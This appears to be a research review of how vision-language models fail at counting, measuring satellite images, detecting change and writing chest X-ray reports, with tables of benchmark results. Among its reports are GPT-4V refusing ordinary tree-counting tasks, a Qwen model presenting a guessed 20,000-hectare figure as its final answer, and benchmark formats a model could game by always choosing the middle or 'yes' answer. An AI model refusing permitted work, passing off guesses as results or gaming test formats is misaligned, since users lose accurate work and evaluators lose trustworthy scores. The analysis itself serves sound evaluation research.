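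The detector's mistakes also carried over into the VLMs' answers, where false detections became commission errors. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold to 0.3 added more false detections to the lists, and every model did worse than with the standard list. Molmo2 dropped by 16.9 points to about 58%, well below its score with no list.

This remedy suits photographs with several whole objects, such as people or bowls. It would not have helped with the altered animals and logos unless someone had trained the detector to find legs or stripes.

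### Zooming, cropping and drawing on the image

Enlarging the legs in a picture may not help a model notice a fifth one. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on altered pictures accompanied by crops or enlarged views of the relevant area. For counting, the most useful view compared, an enlarged panel beside the full picture, still lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points. Showing GPT-5 the normal and altered pictures together raised its accuracy from 15% to 27%, though it had scored 93% on normal pictures alone. To make the test hard, the prompts reminded the models of the usual fact before asking the question.

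These results seem to conflict with the 21-point gain from removing backgrounds. The likely explanation is that an enlarged panel still shows the whole subject, so the model can recognise it and fall back on the usual number. The *CounterCount* experiments support this. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some images had unrealistic counts also raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and turning on reasoning raised it by 3.8 points in the four models tested. All of these gains are small compared with the 42-point gap between normal and altered images.

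Models that can crop and zoom for themselves don't always do so. Vo and colleagues found that o4-mini used its image tools on only 30% of questions, and that having the tools raised its accuracy from 23% to 25%. It did better on questions where it spent longer using them. In the one case that *GroundCount* covers, drawing boxes on the photograph raised Molmo2's counting accuracy from 67.4% to 71.1%, about half the gain it got from the same detections written out as text.

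## Counting and measuring in satellite images

A model can say that a dog has four legs without counting them, but car parks have no usual number of cars, so a model that can't count the cars has no familiar answer to give. It may still describe the car park well. *Good at captioning, bad at counting* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) found that GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading VLM at the time, was much better at describing images taken from above than at counting the objects in them. Given five options, the model picked the right name for 67% of 602 US landmarks seen from the air, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers also judged its captions to be more detailed than the human captions in their test set.

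| Objects | Images | Average error | Mean relative error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1,000 | 2.9 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Buildings | 933 | 32 | undefined | 0.68 |
| Trees | 194 | 23 | 189% | 0.25 |
| Animals | 112 | 7.0 | 94% | 0.08 |

R² measures how closely the model's counts rise and fall with the true ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The value for animals means that the answers were almost unrelated to the number of animals in the picture. But a higher R² doesn't make a count accurate. LLaVA-v1.5, an early open model, had the best R² for trees (0.35) but was still off by an average of 148 trees per image. Qwen-VL-Chat was off by an average of 8.4 million. For cars, a specialist program had an average error of 0.25.

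With a plain prompt, GPT-4V refused to count trees so often that its results were meaningless, so Zhang and Wang told it that it could count accurately and must not refuse. It still refused 21% of the time, and the errors above exclude those refusals.

GPT-4V was also poor at locating objects. When it had to draw a box around a described object, the overlap between its box and the correct one averaged 16% of the total area the two boxes covered. *GeoSolver* (2026) reports that commercial models typically score below 15% on this measure.

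*GEOBench-VLM* (Danish, Munir and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap with multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o scored 71.1% on understanding scenes, such as recognising an airport, but 39.7% on counting. LLaVA-OneVision, the best counter, scored 43.8%. Each counting question had five options, so guessing would score 20%. The wrong options were 20% or 40% above or below the true count. If every question followed this pattern, a program could have scored 100% without the image by always choosing the middle value. The models evidently didn't do this, but a model trained on such questions might.

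### How SQuID works

*SQuID* (Massih, Cosatto and Min, January 2026) is a benchmark that requires models to give the number itself. It has 2,000 questions about 587 satellite and aerial images with pixels 0.3 to 1 metre wide on the ground. For 1,950 of the questions, a program calculated the answer from segmentation masks in three public datasets. It found each connected region of a class such as forest or water, converted pixels to metres and hectares, measured areas and distances, and filled in a question template. Every question includes the pixel width, so the models have the scale they normally lack.

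The questions come in three tiers:

- Tier 1 (710 questions) asks for single quantities, such as the number of buildings or the percentage of the image that is barren land.
- Tier 2 (616 questions) adds spatial relationships, for instance how many buildings stand within 100 metres of water.
- Tier 3 (674 questions) combines conditions. One question asks for all patches of barren land larger than a hectare, and then how much of their area lies within 200 metres of forest.

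People who examine the same image give slightly different numbers, so SQuID accepts a range of answers. To set the ranges, ten researchers answered the remaining 50 questions. For each numeric question, the team calculated the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = median of |one person's answer − median answer|

The MAD averaged 1.7 percentage points for percentages and 19% of the median for counts. SQuID therefore accepts percentages within 1.7 points of the true value and counts within 19% of it. The margin for counts is at least one, and the limits are rounded outward, so the accepted range for 14 buildings is 11 to 17. The margin is 2.25 points for percentages that involve a distance and 2.25% for areas in hectares. The team took the hectare margin from the distance questions because nobody had estimated areas in hectares.

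These ranges are strict, because about half of the annotators' answers to a typical question will differ from the median by more than the MAD. When Massih and colleagues scored the annotators against their own consensus, only 62.6% of the answers passed. Thirteen AI systems scored between 12% and 46% on the same 50 questions.

The annotators agreed closely on counts but much less on proximity, such as how much of a forest lies within 100 metres of water. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.959 for counts and 0.424 for proximity. The answers calculated from masks don't depend on the annotators, but the margin for proximity questions does, so their low agreement gives it a weak basis.

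The true answer to 102 questions is zero, so they test whether a model reports things that are not there. The scoring of these questions is stricter for areas than for counts. Counts have a margin of at least one, so a model that reports one building near water still passes when there are none. The margin for areas is 2.25% of the true value, which is zero when the true area is zero, so an answer of 0.1 hectares fails.

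### Reading the image or writing code

Massih and colleagues gave GPT-5 (August 2025) the images and asked it to answer directly. They also built a system, first called QVLM and now QASR, in which GPT-5 writes a short program that runs segmentation models on the image and measures the resulting masks. GPT-5 never sees the image in this system. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Number | GPT-5 reading the image | GPT-5 writing code |
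|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 28.1 | 42.0 |
| Tier 1 | 710 | 39.3 | 53.5 |
| Tier 2 | 616 | 34.1 | 54.1 |
| Tier 3 | 674 | 10.8 | 18.8 |
| Number of regions | 178 | 36.5 | 56.7 |
| Percentage covered by one class | 157 | 26.8 | 36.9 |
| Largest or smallest region | 166 | 16.3 | 33.7 |
| Area within a distance | 107 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Connected or fragmented | 98 | 26.5 | 81.6 |
| Is one class near another? | 122 | 80.3 | 77.9 |

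Both totals overstate how well the systems measure, because 423 of the questions have only two possible answers. On the 1,577 questions with numeric answers, the published scores work out at about 19% for reading the image and 32% for writing code.

Some of the two-answer questions test very little. GeoChat, an older model built for satellite images, was right on all 172 questions about whether one class covers more land than another, but on only 2.5% of those asking for a percentage. The correct answer to the comparisons was probably always "yes", and GeoChat probably answered "yes" every time. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-30B both scored 26.5% on whether an area was connected or fragmented, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They would get this score if they gave the same answer nearly every time, and a program that always gave the other answer would then score 73.5%, only eight points less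 than the code.

GPT-5 had trouble with counting on both SQuID and the benchmark by Danish and colleagues. When the SQuID team tested it on the latter, it scored 29.6% on counting and 57.3% on other tasks.

Qwen clearly fabricated one of its answers to SQuID. The question asked for the area of vegetation within 200 metres of barren land, which was 105.55 hectares. In its reasoning, Qwen wrote that it had no tool for this calculation and calculated that a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image would cover 25 hectares. It then wrote "Guessing based on problem structure" and gave a final answer of 20,000, with no indication in that answer that it was a guess.

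Specialised training can make models give a number more often without making the number much more accurate. *USAI-Quant* (Wang, Song et al., 2026) tested seven small open models on aerial images of 335 US cities. Asked what share of the land buildings cover, GeoChat gave a number 97.8% of the time but was within 10 percentage points of the reference value only 12.7% of the time. Random guesses between 0% and 100% would be that close 10–20% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B scored just 2.1%, so far below random guessing that the format of its answers may be partly responsible. The reference values came from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map with gaps in some cities, so a few correct answers may also have been marked wrong.

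### One question, step by step

One SQuID question asks how many buildings larger than 0.01 hectares lie within 200 metres of agricultural land. Each pixel is 0.3 metres wide. GPT-5's program works as follows:

1. It asks the segmentation models for farmland and roofs, and they return one area of farmland and 13 roofs.
2. It multiplies the number of pixels in each roof by 0.09 square metres, the ground area of one pixel, and keeps only roofs larger than 100 square metres (0.01 hectares). Seven remain.
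3. It cuts away any part of a roof that is more than 200 metres from the farmland. All seven roofs are at least partly within range.
4. It counts the remaining roofs and returns 7.

The reference answer is 6 and the accepted range is 4 to 8, so the answer of 7 passes. It is off by one, but a user can check the seven roofs against the image.

QASR was still wrong 58% of the time, mostly because of its masks. When Massih and colleagues ran the same programs on the reference masks, accuracy on the 1,950 mask-based questions rose from 42.2% to 82.6%. The segmentation models had an F1 score of about 80% for land cover. F1 combines user's and producer's accuracy, so a mask scoring 80% has many false pixels, many missed ones or both. An area calculated from such a mask will be within 2.25% of the true value only if the false and missed pixels nearly cancel out.

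Later steps can magnify a small error in a mask. If a 1.02-hectare field shrinks to 0.98 hectares in the mask, the program leaves out the whole field when answering a question about fields larger than one hectare. A few missing pixels can also split one region into two. In one failed example, the program correctly counted nine urban regions of at least 0.1 hectares in the predicted mask, but the reference mask had only five. Tier 3 questions chain several such steps. Even with the reference masks, QASR scored only 62.0% on that tier, so some of the programs were wrong too.

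Strict scoring explains only some of the failures. When the team doubled the width of every accepted range, QASR's score rose to only 51.4%, and GPT-5's score when reading the image rose to only 33.9%.

The comparison also favours the code because QASR's segmentation models were trained on the same three datasets that supplied 1,950 of the questions, although on different images. This training could have taught them how each dataset distinguishes, say, barren land from farmland. With masks from SAM-3 or RemoteSAM, two segmentation models built for broader use, QASR scored only 22–23%, less than GPT-5 scored when answering directly from the image. GPT-5 also ran at its minimal reasoning setting, so its direct score may understate its ability.

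### Do patches destroy the detail?

In the January version of their paper, Massih and colleagues attributed the low scores to VLM architecture, concluding that patch-based encoders "cannot preserve pixel-level indexing". In the current version, they call it an open question whether encoding loses the information or models have not learned to use it.

A small number of tokens doesn't necessarily mean that an encoder has lost detail. An encoder with patches of 16 by 16 pixels turns an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 vectors. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and its vector may hold about 1,000 numbers, which is enough room for all of them. Models that merge many patches have to compress the image. In Gemma 3, for example, one vector stands for 56 by 56 pixels, or 9,408 colour values. An encoder can also discard detail that it has room for if its training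 doesn't reward keeping it.

Some SQuID questions require little fine detail. One patch in a 64 by 64 grid covers 0.024% of the image, so the accepted margin of 1.7 percentage points equals about 71 patches. A model that recognised the main type of land in each patch and added up the patches should usually get an answer within that margin. GPT-5's answers were within the margin on 26.8% of the percentage questions.

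Two of the team's experiments are also evidence against the January claim. In one, they replaced QASR's usual segmentation network with one built on DINOv3, an encoder that uses 16-pixel patches, and the system still scored 36.9%. This test is imperfect because the layers trained around DINOv3 may have supplied some of the fine detail. In the other, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 75,687 similar questions, which raised its score from 16.1% to 40.7%. The model still used patches, so patches alone can't explain its earlier errors, though some of the gain may come from learning which answers are typical.

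However, having fewer tokens does make very small objects harder for a model to find. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, gave Gemini 3.8 the same pixels with three different token budgets. As the budget grew, the model found 44%, then 54%, then 71% of 8-pixel objects. The smallest buildings counted in SQuID are about 33 pixels wide, so this effect probably explains less of the failure there.

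### Scenes too large for one look

The effect matters more for a whole satellite scene, which can be 10,000 pixels wide. Shi and colleagues measure the width of an object in visual tokens:

S = m × s / t

Here m is the object's width in the original image, s is the image's rescaling factor, and t is the width of a token in pixels. They recommend an S of at least 1.5. Suppose the scene is 10,000 pixels on each side, a car is 15 pixels wide, and the model accepts 8,192 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels, the limit they used for GPT-6.1. The scene has to shrink to about 2,900 pixels on each side, so the car becomes about 4 pixels wide and S is only 0.14. Showing the whole scene at an S of 1.5 would take (10,000 × 1.5 / 15)² = 1,000,000 tokens, split across more than 120 images.

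Cutting the scene into pieces also reduces the number of objects the model must find at once, and the number that models can handle is rising quickly. On synthetic images with objects at an S of 1.5, GPT-6.1 found about 90% of the targets when an image held 300, while GPT-5.6 managed this only up to about 130. Gemini 4 reached at least 40 targets, compared with about 16 for Gemini 3.8. The study's other images were mainly floor plans, drawings and everyday photographs, so the limits for satellite images may differ.

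In *GeoScope*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, all of them open, on aerial images. Every model undercounted by more and more once a view held more than a certain number of objects, about five for most of them. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 10 for a picture with 33 vehicles, and its answers beyond its limit were often round numbers.

The GeoScope system splits a view whenever the model reports more than five objects, asks again about each part and adds up the answers. This raised the total for the 33 vehicles from 10 to 30. Splitting every view would add invented objects, because the model reports an average of one or two objects in an empty part. At that rate, a fixed grid of 16 cells over an empty car park would produce 16 to 32 invented cars.

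GeoScope also calculates directions instead of asking a model to judge them. Even when rectangles marked both objects in the image, Qwen3-VL-8B judged the direction from one to the other correctly only about two thirds of the time. GeoScope has the model locate each object, then calculates the direction from the box coordinates.

GeoScope improved Qwen3-VL-8B's counts over whole scenes by 16.8 points on UHR-Micro, a benchmark of very large images that scores counts by the size of the error. Splitting accounted for 15.6 of those points. GeoScope's 11.4-point gain on the MME-RealWorld benchmark is harder to interpret because one of the answer options there is that the image does not show the number. This option is correct for only 5 of the 1,226 counting questions, but the unaided models chose it for 18–57% of the test questions. When Deng and colleagues restricted Qwen3-VL-8B to the numeric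 options, it did about as well without splitting as GeoScope did. Much of Qwen3-VL-8B's apparent weakness at counting on this benchmark therefore came from choosing the option that gives no number.

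## Reporting change between satellite images of the same place

A model that miscounts buildings in one satellite image can also report new buildings that don't exist when it compares two. If it counts 40 houses in a 2020 image of a village and 46 in a 2025 image, its counting errors alone could explain the difference. The standard VLM pipeline has no stage that subtracts one image from the other. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) added one in *Decoding the Delta* and called their model Delta-LLaVA.

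### Questions made from change maps

To train and test the model, the team started with three public collections of satellite images, with maps showing the type of land cover that changed at each pixel. Two contain image pairs, and the third contains series of images from three dates. For each pair, a program listed the changes, such as bare ground becoming a building, counted the changed patches and calculated their share of the image. GPT-4o turned these figures into questions and answers, which people then checked.

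The result was 180,876 questions about what changed, where, by how much, and in what direction the land was developing. Some are about the whole image, and others are about a point or box marked on a changed area. Only 7% are multiple-choice, and the rest require written answers. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly for one of the two collections of image pairs.

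| Model | Whole image, one correct option | Marked area, one correct option | Whole image, several correct options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.2 | 57.9 | 31.4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.7 | 48.7 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7 | 53.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.7 | 42.5 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.2 | 38.6 | 24.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 56.2 | 32.7 | 23.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 50.3 | 38.6 | 25.5 |
| Delta-LLaVA | 64.2 | 60.7 | 43.4 |

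Delta-LLaVA's lead in the first column is small. The percentages in that column all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 201 questions, so it probably answered only five more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its 12-point lead on questions with several correct options is much harder to attribute to chance.

The gap between Delta-LLaVA and the general-purpose models was widest on the three-date series, where Delta-LLaVA scored 70.39% and no general-purpose model scored above 42%. Li and colleagues attribute such results to "multi-temporal blindness", meaning that general-purpose models can interpret each image but have no built-in way to compare images from different dates.

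The scores alone don't establish this, because Delta-LLaVA had trained on questions from the same collections and the general-purpose models had not. On DVL-Bench, which it had not trained on, Delta-LLaVA scored 58.3%, compared with 54.1% for InternVL3 and 51.5% for GPT-4.1. Its lead over the best general-purpose model was about 4 points, down from at least 28 on the three-date series. The two sets of questions differ, but training on the same collections probably explains much of the larger gap.

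### What the added components do

Li and colleagues also removed Delta-LLaVA's new components one at a time, which is a better test of their explanation. The complete model averaged 61.0% on questions with one correct option.

The most important component roughly predicts which areas changed and adds this information to the visual tokens before the language model receives them. Without it, accuracy fell to 50.9%, below GPT-4.1's score on either type of question with one correct option. Training on the dataset was therefore not enough by itself to beat a good general-purpose model.

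Another component performs the subtraction. If F₁ and F₂ are the encoder's vectors for the same position at the two dates, it calculates

D = |F₁ − F₂|

and uses D to strengthen the signal where the images differ. Removing it lowered accuracy to 55.3%.

The last component addresses image order. In an ordinary language model, each token can use information only from earlier tokens, so the second image's tokens can use information from the first image but not the reverse. Li and colleagues found that swapping the images made performance worse. They therefore blocked the visual tokens of each date from using information from the other date's, while letting the text that follows use both. Accuracy without this block was 56.8%.

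These results show that explicit comparison helped this model, but they don't measure how often it invents a change, because the test questions come from maps of real changes.

### Captions for pairs in which nothing changed

Datasets for change captioning, the task of describing the difference between two images in words, include unchanged pairs. LEVIR-CC has 10,077 pairs of small satellite images from Texas, taken 5 to 15 years apart, and 5,039 of them show no change. In *Towards Comprehensive Interactive Change Understanding in Remote Sensing*, Xue, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM on this dataset. They gave unchanged pairs answers such as "the scene is the same as before" so that the model would not learn to describe a change every time. In *Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models* (2026), about half of the training captions for satellite images also say that nothing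 changed.

The usual scores for captions are poor at detecting invented changes. BLEU-1 is essentially the share of words in the model's caption that also appear in a reference caption, and BLEU-2 to BLEU-4 also compare sequences of up to two, three or four words. If the reference for an unchanged pair is "there is no change in the area near the road", the caption "there is a new building in the area near the road" shares 8 of its 11 words with it and scores 73% on BLEU-1, even though the building is invented. The caption "Both images look identical" is correct but scores zero. Using several reference captions makes a correct caption more likely to match one, but it also gives a false caption more words to match.

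Only a few words in a caption carry the facts. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *RSICCLLM*, identify these as the object, direction, verb and quantity. They swapped such words to create false captions that still read naturally, then trained a model to prefer the true ones. This training stage, which also used flawed captions written by the model, raised BLEU-1 only from 80.1 to 81.3. Either the training corrected few facts or correcting them barely changed the score.

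Word overlap can also rank models in the wrong order. In *From Pixels to Hierarchical Sequences* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two annotators checked a random sample of 1,000 descriptions against the images. They accepted 60% of those by Qwen3-VL-235B and 51% of those by the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B, but the larger model scored lower on BLEU-1 (5.3, compared with 11.9).

### Scoring unchanged pairs separately

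*RSRCC* (Kazoom, Gigi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for changed and unchanged cases separately. Its benchmark has 126,000 questions about specific changes, such as a new building or a cleared patch of trees. The team compared land-cover masks to find candidate changes, used other models to filter out doubtful ones, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

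| Model | Yes-or-no, changed | Yes-or-no, unchanged | Four options, changed | Four options, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.8 | 39.1 | 49.7 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.0 | 39.0 | 46.9 | 28.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.7 | 32.0 | 31.3 | 23.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.7 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 19.8 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The last column is the clearest measure of invented change. For an unchanged pair, the correct option is that nothing changed, and the other three describe changes that did not happen. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to choose the correct option about 70% of the time, while random guessing would fail 75% of the time. Bad labels are unlikely to explain this, because people who reviewed a set of these questions accepted 99% of the answers for unchanged pairs.

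The overall score doesn't show how much worse Gemini 2.5 Pro did on unchanged pairs. Its total for yes-or-no questions was 68.3%, close to its score on changed pairs, which means that about 95% of the questions were about changed pairs. With equal numbers of both, it would have scored 54.5%. If "yes" is the correct answer for every changed pair, a program that always answered "yes" would score about 95%. BLEU-1, which measures word overlap, doesn't show the problem either, since Gemini's written answers about unchanged pairs scored 81.2.

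VLMs that draw change masks can also report too much change. An and colleagues retrained LISA-7B, a model designed for single images, on pairs of images placed side by side. The retrained model found 73% of the changed pixels, but 83% of the pixels it marked had not changed. ChangeFormer, a conventional change detector, found 79% of the changed pixels, and only 16% of those it marked had not changed. For An and colleagues' own VLM, the figures were 87% and 29%, so not all VLMs have this problem.

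The wording of a question may also matter. When Xue and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether any roads or buildings had changed, it answered "yes" for only 8% of the changed pairs. When they asked where buildings had changed, it named 51% of the correct locations, but 62% of the locations it named were wrong. The second question allowed "no change" as an answer, but it also suggested that something had changed.

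### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose an analyst monitors 10,000 sites and 100 of them have changed. A model detects 90% of the changes and falsely reports change at 10% of the unchanged sites. It flags 90 changed sites and 990 unchanged ones, 1,080 in all, so only 8.3% of its alerts are correct.

Write s for the share of sites that changed, d for the share of changes the model catches and f for its false-alarm rate at unchanged sites. Then

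share of alerts that are real = s × d / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

The share of the model's reported changes that are real is its precision, which mapmakers call the user's accuracy of the "changed" class. The model's overall accuracy is 90%, while a program that never reported a change would score 99%.

Xue and colleagues' published results for their yes-or-no test allow the same calculation for real models. About 52% of their test pairs had changed, and each model's false-alarm rate can be calculated from its accuracy, precision and recall (the share of changes caught). The table applies those rates to 10,000 sites, of which 100 have changed. ChangeVG is the specialised model Xue and colleagues built.

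| Model | Precision in the test | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4v | 67% | 67 | 3,490 | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 89 | 2,850 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 56 | 1,010 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 8 | 120 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89% | 22 | 290 | 7% |
| ChangeVG | 95% | 94 | 470 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 97% | 46 | 140 | 24% |

The models' error rates are the same in both settings, but precision falls because unchanged sites are now 99 times as common as changed ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their error rates on image pairs from Texas may not hold elsewhere. Still, any model with a false-alarm rate of several percent would also lose precision when changes are this rare.

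If 1% of sites have changed and a model catches 90% of those changes, its false-alarm rate must be no more than 0.9% for at least half of its alerts to be real. Showing that the rate is this low requires a large test. Even if a model raises no false alarms on 330 unchanged pairs, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is about 0.9%.

### Damage after a disaster

Alerts are more reliable where change is common. Suppose a model catches 90% of damaged buildings and wrongly flags 10% of intact ones. In a city where 3,000 of 10,000 buildings are damaged, it will flag 2,700 damaged buildings and 700 intact ones, so 79% of its alerts will be real. In a district where only 1% of buildings are damaged, 8.3% of its alerts will be real. A test in the worst-hit area would therefore make the model's alerts look far more reliable than they would be elsewhere.

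GEOBench-VLM, a benchmark by Danish and colleagues, includes a task on assessing damage by comparing images from before and after a disaster. The sources for its tasks involving several dates include xBD, a public dataset of buildings labelled by damage. Other tasks involve detecting changes on the ground and identifying crops and land use from a series of images. The best model, LLaVA-OneVision, scored 41.7% across all the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, about twice the 20% expected from guessing.

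In a separate task, the model is given only an image taken after the disaster and has to identify what caused the damage. Danish and colleagues note that tsunami damage can look like flooding. In one of their examples, only Qwen2-VL of the 13 models recognised damage from seismic activity. EarthDial, a model built for satellite images, scored highest on the category that combines this task with fire risk, at 54%.

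Danish and colleagues say that the multiple-choice format prevents hallucinations. The format does stop a model from writing its own damage report, so it can't be used to measure how often such a report would contain invented damage. A test of that would have to include intact buildings and let the model decide which buildings to report as damaged.

### Newer models that write code

The newest models can analyse satellite data with programs instead of just looking at a picture. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models up to four decades of raw data from several satellites and asked 238 questions about 56 sites. A question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly in all three attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.4% and GPT-6 Sol 84.1%, excluding 12 questions that could not be answered from the data. Always answering "no change" would have scored 13.7%.

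The models were much worse at mapping changes than at calculating. The six best averaged 92.0% on questions they could answer by calculating from measurements in the data, such as trends in greenness, but 61.1% on questions that required them to map a change from the images.

The team also tested whether false readings from one satellite would lead the models to report false changes. In most of the 22 cases, the team altered that satellite's readings from 2018 onward by up to 20% and left the data from the other satellites alone. Of the answers that had been right in all three attempts, 53.5% became wrong. The models followed the altered readings, so these errors had a basis in the data, unlike fabricated numbers. But the models could have found the fault by checking the other satellites.

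The 12 excluded questions test fabrication more directly. They cover periods with too few clear observations for any conclusion, so the correct answer is "insufficient evidence". Opus 5.5 gave that answer in 35 of 36 attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 5. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra also gave it wrongly, in 46–67% of their attempts at a group of 41 answerable questions about events such as forest loss and fires, mostly without opening an image.

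### What a test of invented change needs

A test should include unchanged pairs in the same proportion as the user's work does, or report the false-alarm rate separately so that users can apply the formula to their own sites. The unchanged pairs should also resemble the sites the user monitors, because a false-alarm rate measured on Texan suburbs may not hold for farmland.

The simplest control is to submit the same image twice. Any change the model reports is then invented, so the test needs no labels. However, a model can learn to recognise near-identical images without learning to compare different ones. Xie, Li and Meng (2026) showed this in *Is It Still There?* by splitting single videos of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes, in which nothing had changed, into two sets of frames. Untrained VLMs reported changes in 83–93% of these pairs. After training, Qwen3.5 reported changes in 9%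 of pairs when the two sets had similar viewpoints, but in 70% when they came from the first and second halves of the video, which showed different parts of the scene.

Xie and colleagues concluded that the models could not find the place where an object had been. When a 3D reconstruction located that place and the untrained Qwen3.5 only had to determine whether the object was still there, its false alarm rate on the pairs of video halves fell from 93% to 12%. This problem should be smaller for satellite images, which are usually aligned already. A test should still include slightly shifted images and tall buildings seen from different angles.

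Swapping the dates is a useful check on image pairs that show a change. If a model reports a new building, it should report a demolished one when the images are in the opposite order. A model that reports construction both times may be repeating what usually happens in growing suburbs. For pairs that show no change, the model should report "no change" in either order.

A test also needs unchanged pairs from different seasons, such as a field before and after harvest, to compare with unchanged pairs from the same season. The difference between the two false-alarm rates shows how much the season contributes. The question should specify what counts as a change, because a harvested field looks different.

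Models can also give different answers for reasons unrelated to the season. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this in their satellite experiment with eight placebo cases, in which they removed a random 5% of the clear images and left the readings unchanged. Repeating each seasonal question with a different image from the same week would serve the same purpose.

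## Changes over time in chest X-ray reports

Chest X-ray reports allow a simpler test of invented change than submitting the same satellite image twice. A researcher gives a model one X-ray and checks whether its report compares the X-ray with an earlier one. Radiologists routinely make such comparisons, such as noting that an effusion (fluid around a lung) has grown since the last exam. A single X-ray can show some of a patient's history, such as a healed rib or surgical wires, but it can't show whether an effusion is growing. If the model reports growth, the claim is fabricated, even if the effusion did grow.

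This makes the error unusually easy to count. The comparison is unsupported regardless of what the image contains, so nobody has to interpret the X-ray or agree on what it shows. A program can find most of these comparisons by searching the reports for words such as "unchanged" and "worsened".

Models that do receive earlier scans can still compare them incorrectly with the current one, for example by reporting that a stable effusion has grown. They can also describe every change from one visit to the next correctly but get the overall course of the illness wrong.

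### Where the invented comparisons come from

The models learned phrases such as "unchanged" from reports written by radiologists. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) examined MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and their radiologists' reports. It listed 18 words that usually signal a comparison and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. "Unchanged" appeared in 28.5%, "prior" in 24.8% and "stable" in 19.0%. The 76.3% figure somewhat overstates how many reports make comparisons, because some of the words have other uses. For example, "degenerative changes in the spine" describes wear rather than a change since an earlier scan.

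The radiologists who wrote the reports could see earlier scans, but developers often trained report-writing models on one exam at a time. A single X-ray can't show that the heart is "unchanged". But the word is so common in the reports that a model reduces its training error by using it and continues to do so after training. R2Gen, an early report-writing model, described the outlines of the heart and central chest as "stable" in a sample report that Ramesh and colleagues reproduce.

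### Early remedies, 2022 to 2024

The first remedies date from before 2025 and involved models that are now old. Ramesh and colleagues tried to remove comparisons from the training reports. They edited 103 reports by hand and used them to develop two automatic editors. One found sentences with comparisons and had GPT-3 rewrite them. The other, a small language model, deleted individual words. The small model was better at removing the right words (F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.56) and cheaper, since rewriting the collection with GPT-3 would have cost an estimated $16,560. It cut the number of comparison words in the collection by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074, but damaged some sentences. For example, it deleted "recurrence" from the warning "recurrence of malignancy cannot be excluded".

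The team then retrained a system that assembles new reports from existing ones. Its reports were slightly closer to expert-edited reference reports than before. However, the experts had removed comparisons from those references, so a system that made fewer comparisons would tend to score higher even if it read the X-rays no better. The 68% reduction was in the training text, not in the reports the system produced.

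In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) found that 43.0% of the reports their model, RadTex, generated from single X-rays referred to earlier exams it had not been given. They detected these references with a word-matching program, then used the same program to delete sentences with comparisons from the training reports and trained the model again. Invented comparisons fell by 99.8%, but the reports' accuracy in identifying common conditions fell by 4.0%. Part of that loss may have come from deleting whole sentences, because a sentence that compares two scans often describes the current one as well. Quigley and colleagues suggest that rewriting the sentences might reduce accuracy less.

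The 99.8% is probably too favourable because the program that filtered the training reports also counted the remaining errors. The filter removed sentences containing "prior" or "compar" (the stem of "compared" and "comparison"). The model trained on the filtered reports would seldom use those words but could still write "stable" or "improved". In a sample report, it calls the central chest "stable in appearance" and an effusion "residual", and both phrases imply an earlier scan. If the program missed such phrases, the original 43.0% was too low.

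### Training a model to prefer reports without comparisons

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, further trained a model that had already learned to write reports. They had GPT-4 edit about 20,000 reports to remove comparisons with earlier exams. GPT-4 rewrote sentences that contained information about the current scan, so "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". It deleted sentences such as "Cardiac size is unchanged", which doesn't tell a doctor whether the heart is enlarged. The model then learned to prefer each edited report to its original.

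The method, direct preference optimization, works with the probabilities that the model assigns to whole reports. Write x for the X-ray and prompt, and y for a report. The further training changes the log-probability of that report by

g(y) = log p_new(y | x) − log p_old(y | x)

and its goal is to minimise

loss = −log σ( β × [g(edited report) − g(original report)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β was 0.1 in this study. At the start, both values of g are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the edited report's log-probability then rises by 20 more than the original's, the loss falls to 0.13.

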